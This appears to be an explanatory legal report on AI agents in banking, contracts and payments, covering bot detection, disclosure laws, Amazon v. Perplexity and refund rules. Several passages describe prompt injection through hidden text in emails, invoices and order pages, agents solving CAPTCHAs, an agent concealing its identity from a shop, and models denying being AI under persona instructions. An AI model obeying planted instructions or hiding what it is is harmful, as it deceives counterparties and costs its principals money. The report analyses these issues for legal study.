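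The objection is that a check at account opening reveals very little about what happens later. Suppose the bank verifies the bakery in January. In June, a criminal hides instructions in a supplier's email, and the agent follows them and sends $2,000 to a stranger. The bank's file is still accurate, but the bank couldn't have used it to predict the payment. A dishonest bookkeeper could cause the same trouble, but an agent can make hundreds of small payments before anybody looks at the account.

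Regulators never expected identification to prevent this by itself. Under the interagency guidance, it is only one part of a bank's program. Banks also have to report suspicious activity, but Gorelov warns that the monitoring systems behind those reports look for unusual human behaviour, and that an agent's constant automatic transfers can make them less reliable. A bank could do better by checking each payment against what the bakery allowed. This function-based test would work the same way for the bookkeeper. The bank would still need the name in the file to know whose permission counts.

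## Rules that depend on telling humans from software

A bank can ask a new customer for a passport, but most websites receive only what a visitor types and clicks. A rule that treats people and software differently on those sites depends on someone being able to tell them apart. If nobody can, the rule binds only the software whose owners admit to using it.

### Whether people can tell

Researchers usually measure how well people can tell humans from software with a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with two hidden partners, one human and one a program, and then picks the one they think is human. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

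In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at the same time. The study had 284 participants, who each completed eight rounds, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, only 23% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at the task.

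A longer conversation may help people tell humans from software. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), and only one participant mistook the program for a human. But they used GPT-4, an older model, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the extra time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland in May 2026 that a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed. Judges could ask anything they liked and saw both answers side by side, though only 36 people took part.

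People do better with speech, or did until recently. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. At that rate, a call centre that sorted 1,000 similar calls by ear would get about 270 wrong. Nine AI models did worse on the same task, averaging 45%, and the best reached 63%. Several of them labelled most dialogues as human.

### Puzzles and direct questions

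Websites more often rely on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as copying distorted letters or dragging a jigsaw piece into its gap. The website uses a visitor's ability to solve the puzzle as evidence that the visitor is human, so the test works only while software can't solve it.

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents on ten types of puzzle. Four agents made no mistakes on the text-copying puzzles. The best agent overall, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of all the puzzles. For eight of the puzzle types, the researchers then also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. With this check, the Claude agent's success rate on those types fell from 88% to 24%. The highest rate was 45%, achieved by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

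An agent that succeeds 45% of the time would get through at least once in three independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³), so a site also has to limit attempts. New designs can be much harder for agents. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of a new set of puzzles and the best agent solved 5.9%. However, developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones. Harder puzzles also shut out some people. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), human participants failed almost 7% of the time.

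*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes the reverse test, a timed challenge meant to admit only AI agents because people can't work fast enough to pass. A person can still get an agent to take it, which limits its use as a test of category.

People can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but the answer depends heavily on the model's instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) covers sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. They acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in an average of 36% when told to play a professional. On the first question, the rate was 35% for a financial adviser and 4% for a neurosurgeon. The questions were about knowledge and expertise, so an answer that didn't mention AI was not necessarily a denial. An added sentence telling the models to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure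 from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%.

Blunter questions were no more effective in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams. The researchers told three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to keep up a human persona, then challenged each with five questions, twenty times per question. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. These models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently. But in both studies the company or person writing the instructions had a large influence on the answer, which is a good reason to put a legal duty on that company or person.

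### Duties to disclose

California has had such a law since July 1, 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the bot is used to deceive people in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Whoever uses the bot is liable unless they clearly disclose that it is a bot. If the bakery's agent emailed a human salesperson at the flour mill without mentioning that it was software, the bakery probably wouldn't be liable unless it meant to deceive the mill.

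A second California law covers companion chatbots, which offer something like friendship. Since January 1, 2026, their operators have had to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it doesn't depend on intent. Since August 2, 2026, developers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them to let people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Systems already on the market get a few extra months to meet a separate duty in the same article to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

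Article 50 is more robust than it looks because it exempts systems that are obviously AI. Callers don't need to be told that a clumsy telephone menu is a machine, but they do need to be told when they would mistake an artificial voice for a person's. As AI becomes more convincing, fewer systems qualify for the exemption, without lawmakers having to amend the rule.

Fraudsters will ignore both approaches. Article 50 also protects only humans, so it doesn't require a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's computers.

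### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon used anti-hacking laws to try to keep such an agent out of its store. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store and then changed course without telling Amazon. Amazon sued in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

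The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it.

District judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in a preliminary order dated March 9, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Perplexity had to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data they had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney found strong evidence that the Assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. On that view, a shop can admit a customer but refuse the customer's agent, even though both use the same password.

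The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026), the court concluded that Perplexity had probably never "accessed" Amazon's computers. It didn't decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took this to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so they had to decide who was using it. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore held that the customer accesses the store, with the Assistant's help.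 They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary shoppers, as accomplices to Perplexity's unauthorised access.

This reasoning depends heavily on where the software runs. If an agent used a browser on its developer's servers, the developer's computers would contact Amazon directly, and a court might reach a different result for an identical purchase. Smith limited the ruling to the facts in the record and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other kinds of law. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

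Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21, which relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, and told users that unauthorised agents violated conditions they had agreed to. So whether a shop may treat an agent differently from its customer is now mainly a question of what the customer agreed to.

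Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares them to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the shop. Neither comparison fits very well, because Safari doesn't choose products and a delivery app puts its own business between the restaurant and the diner. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it may have commercial reasons for keeping out other companies' agents as well as the security worries it raised in court. The appeals judges thought its evidence of harm was weak.

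### A law named after bots

Congress wrote a function-based rule for ticket sales in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The Act's central ban forbids any person to circumvent a control that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep the queue in order, whether or not they use a bot. The Act also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it.

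The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York and the people who ran them. It accused them of using automated software and hundreds of accounts in false or borrowed names. They agreed to judgments of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

In August 2025 the commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker that had denied using bots. It alleged that the company and its affiliates used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so no single account needed to break the limit. The alleged offence would have been the same if people had typed in every order by hand. A month later, the commission sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation,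 partly under the same Act, over tickets that brokers had bought beyond the limits.

The Act can still affect harmless agents. Suppose a ticket site enforces its purchase limit with a CAPTCHA, and a fan's agent solves it to buy two tickets. The fan has stayed within the limit, but the agent has arguably circumvented a control. A function-based law that protects whatever controls a website chooses can therefore reintroduce a distinction between humans and software.

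### Credentials, identifiers and a register

If observers can't identify humans by their behaviour, humans could carry proof that they are human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. Cryptography would let holders prove to a website that their credential was valid without giving a name. Each holder would have a different pseudonym at each site, so sites couldn't link the holder's visits even by comparing records.

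A holder could still sell the credential or lend it to an agent, so it wouldn't prove that a person was using the site. For many rules this doesn't matter. For example, an agent with its owner's credential would still get only one free trial, because all of the owner's agents would share the same pseudonym at that site.

To stop anyone from enrolling twice, the issuer of a credential has to check official documents or a physical feature such as the iris. This can exclude people who have no papers, and everyone else has to trust the issuer with sensitive data. If many websites required the credential, an issuer could cut someone off from much of the internet by wrongly refusing them one.

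Agents could carry identifiers instead. The user-agent string is a weak one because any program can change it. In a stronger scheme, an agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with a matching secret key. A website can then check who operates the agent, much as know-your-agent checks are meant to let banks do. But people don't sign their requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person or an agent. An identifier that stays the same everywhere would also let shops pool records of what the agent's owner buys. And as Perplexity's conduct shows, developers have little reason to identify their agents to a shop that will block them.

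In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposes a legal requirement to register AI agents. She starts from the problem of whom to sue. A company doing business in an American state must register an address where it can receive legal papers, so an unpaid supplier doesn't have to track down the shareholders. A public register would similarly link each agent to a human or company that is legally responsible for it, or to the agent's own assets if lawmakers ever made agents legal persons. Private registers already exist or are in development, but Hadfield argues that they can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction. They would not cover a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, for example, because the pedestrian never agreed to their rules.

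Anyone who dealt with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers check that a new employee is legally allowed to work. The government could then use the register as an off-switch without finding the computer the agent ran on, because losing its registration would shut the agent out of lawful business. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses such a scheme.

The flour mill can't know to ask for a registration unless it knows the customer is an agent. It could ask every customer for either a registration or a personhood credential, but then nobody could buy flour without proving they were a registered agent or a human. Lawmakers could instead attach the duty to the transaction by requiring anyone who agrees to a year's supply to name a person or company liable for the bill. The mill would then not need to find out whether a human wrote the order.

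## Contracts signed by software and the question of intention

Knowing which company will pay for the flour helps the mill only if there is a contract to enforce. A contract traditionally requires two parties to agree, and a signature requires an intention to sign. Nobody at the bakery read the terms of the flour deal, and the law doesn't treat software as able to agree to or intend anything, so it isn't obvious where the agreement came from.

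Intention is less of a problem for contracts signed by software than it seems, because courts generally ask what a reasonable person would take someone's words and conduct to mean, not what that person privately intended. A rental agreement, for example, usually binds a customer who signed it without reading it. Courts have applied contract law to machines before. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. But the car park's owner had chosen the price in advance, whereas an AI agent may agree to a price that nobody chose.

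### Electronic agents in American law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has enacted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic messages without human review. This definition covers a stock-ordering program from 1999 as well as the bakery's agent. The act does not give such software legal standing.

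Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, that state's current version of the section, uses the same words. Section 9 attributes a message or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and in their official comments the drafters count what an electronic agent does as an act of whoever uses it. They attribute three kinds of purchase order to the buyer: one on which the buyer types their own name, one on which an employee types the buyer's name with permission, and one that the buyer's computer issues automatically when stock runs low.

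An electronic signature needs "a person with the intent to sign", and the Act's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and other legal entities but not programs. The drafters answer that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". On this view, the bakery's owner supplied the intention by setting the agent to work, before anyone had mentioned a price.

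This works well for a program that reorders flour at a fixed price, because the owner's original decision already contains every important term. The bakery owner, by contrast, meant only to buy cheaper flour without settling the terms, which is a much less specific intention. The drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within preset programming, but wrote that AI might one day let these agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

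Congress passed a similar law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the Act, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't specify when an agent's actions are attributable to a person, which leaves the question largely to state law.

The uniform Act treats mistakes by people and software differently. Suppose the bakery's owner orders on the mill's website and types 1,000 sacks instead of 100. If the site gave no chance to catch the mistake, such as a confirmation screen, section 10 lets the owner cancel, provided the owner tells the mill promptly and returns all the flour unused. This right covers only errors by "an individual", so it doesn't apply if the bakery's agent makes the same mistake. Unless the two businesses had agreed on a security procedure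 that would have caught the error, the bakery has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts are reluctant to release one side from its own mistake unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The drafters created the special right because a machine may ship the goods before anybody can correct the order. That reason applies equally when the buyer is a machine, but this category-based rule will protect fewer buyers as more of them shop through agents. On the other hand, a business can test its software before relying on it, and the present rule gives it a reason to do so.

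### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts trade laws for countries to adopt, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as modern AI can.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what a system does. If they haven't, an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". In the guide that accompanies the text, UNCITRAL (2025) explains this as the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. For the flour contract, that is almost certainly the bakery, not the software firm that hosts the agent. A surprising outcome does not by itself change who the action belongs to. Other law governs any claim the bakery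 has against the software firm.

The drafters also considered a rule for determining what a party intended or knew when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed. They dropped the idea because national laws vary so much. The model law therefore establishes whose contract it is but leaves judges to decide what that party intended or knew.

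Article 8 deals with surprises. It stops the other side from relying on what a system did if two conditions hold:

- the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other side knew, or ought to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If the mill's system offered a year's flour for $1, the bakery couldn't hold the mill to the price, because it ought to realise that something had gone wrong. If the system offered 10% off the usual price, the bakery could probably hold the mill to it. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as odd outputs from a system that works as designed. It is optional, because the drafters generally wanted to avoid separate contract rules for software and some countries may already have adequate rules on mistake.

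Much of the work on adoption so far has been drafting more models. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth adopted a text in September 2025 to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. Canada, a Commonwealth member, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, which dates from 1996 and now underlies the law in more than 100 jurisdictions. Businesses could also write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms for this purpose, though the May draft did not yet have the European Law Institute's approval.

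### Signatures and seals in Europe

The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 divides electronic signing by category of signer. Only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, instead creates an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it. A "qualified" signature, the most secure grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal only creates a presumption that the document came from the company and is intact.

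Signatures also require tighter control of the key than seals do. For the more secure grades of signature, the signer must be able to keep the signing key under their "sole control", whereas a company need only have its sealing key under its control. A European bakery could therefore let its agent apply the company's seal fairly comfortably, but giving the agent the owner's personal signing key would be much harder to reconcile with the regulation.

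None of this would stop the agent from buying flour, because the regulation leaves the formation of contracts to other law and most ordinary sales need no signature. The category matters where the law requires a signed document. In Germany, for example, an employer who wants to limit a job to a fixed term needs handwritten or qualified electronic signatures, so an agent could draft the contract but a human would have to sign it. Whether that is sensible depends on what the signature is for. A seal works equally well if the signature only proves where a document came from, but if it is meant to make someone think before committing, a signature that software adds on its own defeats the purpose.

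### Why agency law doesn't simply apply

The law of agency governs people who make contracts for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to be a person. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunctioning program has the same legal consequences for its user as any other faulty tool. In July 2026 Delaware proposed a new type of company for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). If such a company were a legal person, it might qualify as an agent even though its program would not.

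Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that software doesn't fit agency law. Agency begins when two people consent to it, and software can't consent. Agency law also relies on penalties. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose their pay or have to honour the deal personally, but Desai and Riedl argue that a program has no comparable concern about liability.

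The choice between "tool" and "agent" can change who pays, because agency law protects principals too. Suppose the human bookkeeper signs a deal that the bakery never authorised. The bakery can refuse it unless its own words or conduct gave the mill reason to think she had authority, or it later approves the deal. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if courts treat software literally as a tool, the bakery has to answer for whatever its software agrees to, unless it has some other defence such as mistake. It could end up worse off than if it had hired a careless human. Courts might avoid this by applying the rules on authority by analogy. The uniform Act arguably allows this, since it leaves the effect of an attributed message to the circumstances and to other law.

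Desai and Riedl reply that good software design can prevent many of these disputes. Programs usually interact through application programming interfaces (APIs), which fix what information one program must send another and what it will get back. In one of their examples, a customer, Marla, asks an agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several shops and recommends one at $399. Once she agrees, it sends her details to the shop, whose system contacts her bank before the phonograph leaves the warehouse. Marla can ask the bank to alert her to any purchase above $250 and can dispute the charge later. Desai and Riedl also think software can tell a seller whom it is buying for and what its limits are more dependably than a human agent, who might prefer to keep quiet. For matters that no interface can check, they want developers to train models to follow something like an agent's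 duty of loyalty.

This is convincing for spending limits, which a computer can check easily, but less so for judgement. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It turned down good offers, sold goods at a loss and fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes. Every one of those deals could have passed through a perfectly designed interface. Some agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, also bypass APIs by using ordinary web pages, so they don't always need a shop's cooperation. Better design would reduce the number of disputes, but courts would still need a rule for those that remained.

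### A crypto exchange and an airline

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how hard it can be to apply the law of mistake to programs. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its author, Maxime Boonen, had set it to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each when it couldn't find enough market prices to work from. One night in April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its market data, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The exchange's software then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. To do so, it bought 309 ether from B2C2 for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

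Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. That defence depends on what the other side knew, but a program had made B2C2's trades. Four of the five judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. They found that he had not planned to exploit such a mistake, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have undone the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing them, and considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

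The majority's approach suits a program like Boonen's, which always gives the same response to the same input. Boonen had typed in the number 10 himself, so the court could investigate his decision. An AI developer's staff don't enter a price for flour, so they make no comparable decision. A court could examine the principal's instructions instead, but the bakery's owner wrote only "cheaper". Mance's question is more robust because it applies equally well whether a person or a program made the offer, and it resembles the second condition in Article 8. Its drawback is that traders can never be quite sure a deal is final, which is presumably why Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible.

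*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a much smaller case from a tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued a ticket, but according to a page linked in the same answer, the airline didn't allow claims after travel. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline denied liability for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

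In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and compensated Moffatt for relying on careless information from the airline's chatbot. It did not enforce a contract that the chatbot had made, although people often cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promises bind its owner. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned access to computers, not contracts. But Amazon's amended complaint may still lead a court to decide how far a customer's agreement with a shop governs what the customer's agent does.

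### Three orders for flour

Suppose the agent ignores the owner's limit of $2,000 a month and commits the bakery to $2,600 a month for a year, exceeding the limit by $7,200. The mill's system cannot see the owner's instructions. In the United States, the order counts as the bakery's act, and the law of mistake is unlikely to help the bakery because the mill had no reason to suspect anything. Article 8 does not help either, for the same reason. The bakery probably has to pay, and the software firm's terms of service may well leave it without a remedy against that firm. This is harsh but defensible, since the bakery chose the agent and could have told the mill about the limit. If the agent had attached a mandate showing the $2,000 limit, the mill would have known that the deal was unauthorised, just as it would from an owner's note about what the bookkeeper could spend.

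The problem is different if the mill is dishonest and its order page contains text, invisible to people, that instructs any AI agent to choose a five-year contract. Contract law lets the victim of a misrepresentation cancel the contract, but it normally requires that a person relied on a false statement, and no person saw this one. English criminal law had a similar difficulty over whether anyone could deceive a machine, until the Fraud Act 2006 extended fraud by false representation to statements submitted to a "system or device". A civil court could reach the same result by treating whatever misled the agent as having misled the bakery. Article 8 achieves this more directly, because a mill that planted the text must have known that the bakery didn't expect a five-year contract. If a hacker planted it, the bakery would have to show that the mill ought to have noticed.

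The hardest case is one where nobody cheats or exceeds a limit. Suppose the owner set no monthly limit, and the two agents agree on a price that follows a wheat index. In return for a discount, the bakery must double its order each time the index falls by a tenth. Neither business had thought of such a clause. It can still be part of a valid contract under section 14, and Article 6 of the model law expressly allows terms that depend on changing data. If the index then falls by a tenth twice, the bakery has to buy four times its original order of flour.

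Under Article 8, the bakery can escape the clause only if the mill ought to have known that the clause would surprise the bakery. The mill's owner hadn't read the clause either. If the test counted only what people at the mill actually knew, the mill would be better off never checking what its software agreed to.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested a better approach in a 2012 case about an airline's booking system. It held that the meaning of an automated message depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, not on how the software is likely to process it. A judge could imagine a reasonable miller reading the doubling clause and ask whether that miller would have believed that a bakery with six employees wanted it. That would give the mill a reason to check for strange terms, using its staff or more software. But the test works only if a human reader can tell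 a strange term from a clever one, and readers will be less able to do so as agents negotiate contracts too complicated for the people they bind to follow.

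## Payments made by agents and the question of authorisation

The flour contract settles what the bakery owes the mill, but not who loses the money if the agent pays the wrong account. That depends mainly on whether the bakery authorised the payment. If a thief empties an account with a stolen password, the customer hasn't authorised the payment, and the bank usually has to refund it. If customers send the money themselves, the loss normally stays with them, even if somebody tricked them, because the bank followed their instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters persuaded a British woman to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no duty to hold back payments she had clearly ordered herself.

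The authorisation test is fairly easy to apply when either the customer or a thief makes the payment. It is harder to apply when an agent follows a criminal's hidden instructions, because the agent has the customer's permission to pay bills but is also doing what the criminal wants.

### Two uncertain refunds in Britain

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the London security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical example. A very small business lets its agent pay everyday invoices under £1,000 by itself. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay into a different account, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction, and the fraudster gets the money. The owner hasn't clicked on a bad link or approved the payment.

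The first route to a refund covers payments the customer didn't authorise. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But a payer can consent in advance, as with a standing order, and RUSI expects banks to argue that the owner did so when setting up the agent.

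The owner's best reply is that the consent covered invoices from real suppliers, not a transfer to a criminal. The strength of this reply depends on what the owner allowed. Permission to pay existing suppliers using bank details the business has already checked is much narrower than permission to pay any invoice that arrives, and RUSI points out that the rules don't make clear which of these a customer consents to by switching on an agent. If the human bookkeeper had fallen for the same invoice, most banks would call the payment authorised, since paying invoices is her job. So the bank probably has the better argument unless the owner's permission was narrow. Even then, the bank could refuse a refund if the owner had been grossly negligent with the account's security details, for instance by pasting the password into an agent nobody had vetted.

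The second route is for authorised payments. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers individuals, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, and its rules call all of them "consumers". The fraudster must have acted dishonestly to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making the transfer, but in the invoice example the fraudster deceived only software.

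Read literally, the definition seems to exclude the payment. But a limited company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it, so the scheme must already treat deceiving the bookkeeper as deceiving the company. Treating the company's software the same way would be a modest and consistent extension. A bank that relies on the agent's payment as the customer's own act under the first route has a weak case for saying, under the second, that the customer had nothing to do with it. But the rules don't require the bank to be consistent, and RUSI concludes that the payment may qualify for neither refund, because it may count as authorised under the first route and lack the human involvement needed under the second.

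The scheme also has an exception for gross negligence. *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), from the banks' trade association UK Finance, reports that the association's members find it unclear how this exception applies to agents. British banks usually warn a payer when the name on an invoice doesn't match the name on the account. If an agent clicks past that warning, no human has ignored it, but a bank might say that the owner was reckless to let software handle warnings.

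### Regulation E and the word "person"

The United States has no general scheme for refunding people who were tricked into paying, so refunds depend more on whether a payment counts as unauthorised. For consumers' bank accounts and debit cards, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer" without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. A "person" is a natural person or an organisation, such as a company or a partnership.

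However, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the person who made it with an access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account, so a password counts. Under the official commentary on the regulation, if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable for the extra transfers until they notify the bank.

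Suppose Ana gives her bank password to a shopping agent and asks it to buy a coat for up to $300, and it spends $900. Because the agent isn't a person under the regulation, a court could treat it as Ana's tool and find that she initiated the transfer herself. The court could instead find that the company running the agent made the transfer, and that Ana had furnished her password to that company, which is a person under the regulation. Ana pays the $900 either way, as she would if she had given her password to a relative who overspent.

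The answer matters more if hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $900 to a stranger. Ana would argue that the stranger initiated the transfer, and that because the stranger is a person who had no authority and never received a password from her, her bank would have to refund all but $50 at most if she reported the theft promptly. The bank would answer that the stranger only persuaded the agent, and that the agent, or the company behind it, made the transfer with a password Ana had supplied. American law generally gives no refund to a consumer who is talked into sending money, and the bank would say the same rule applies when someone talks her agent into it. Regulation E doesn't say whether supplying text to a program counts as initiating a transfer. People have long naturally treated a criminal who uses malware as the one who moves the money, which favours Ana, but her agent, unlike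 most malware, had her permission to spend.

In a third case, reading "person" literally would produce an absurd result. If an agent found Ana's password by itself and used it without anyone telling it to, no "person other than the consumer" would have initiated the transfer, so it wouldn't count as unauthorised. The word "person" was meant to cover every possible thief, but it would leave out the agent. To avoid that result, a court would presumably look for a company behind the software.

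Regulation E does not protect the bakery, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers fall mostly under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Article 4A generally lets a bank hold a business to a payment if the bank accepted the payment in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bakery would therefore often be bound by a payment that its own agent made with the correct password. Credit cards have their own rules, so a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase can depend on which card the agent used, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes.

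### What American banks did

In October 2026, large American banks were finding other companies' agents inside customer accounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that these agents had generally logged in with the customer's permission and password, which most banks' rules prohibited. Some had telephoned call centres, and some seemed to act without anyone's instructions. The report relied on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms, although sources said it had begun blocking outside agents.

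Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its website or app, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, and JPMorgan Chase also announced a block. Most banks allow, or are moving towards allowing, software to read account information without moving money, as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken.

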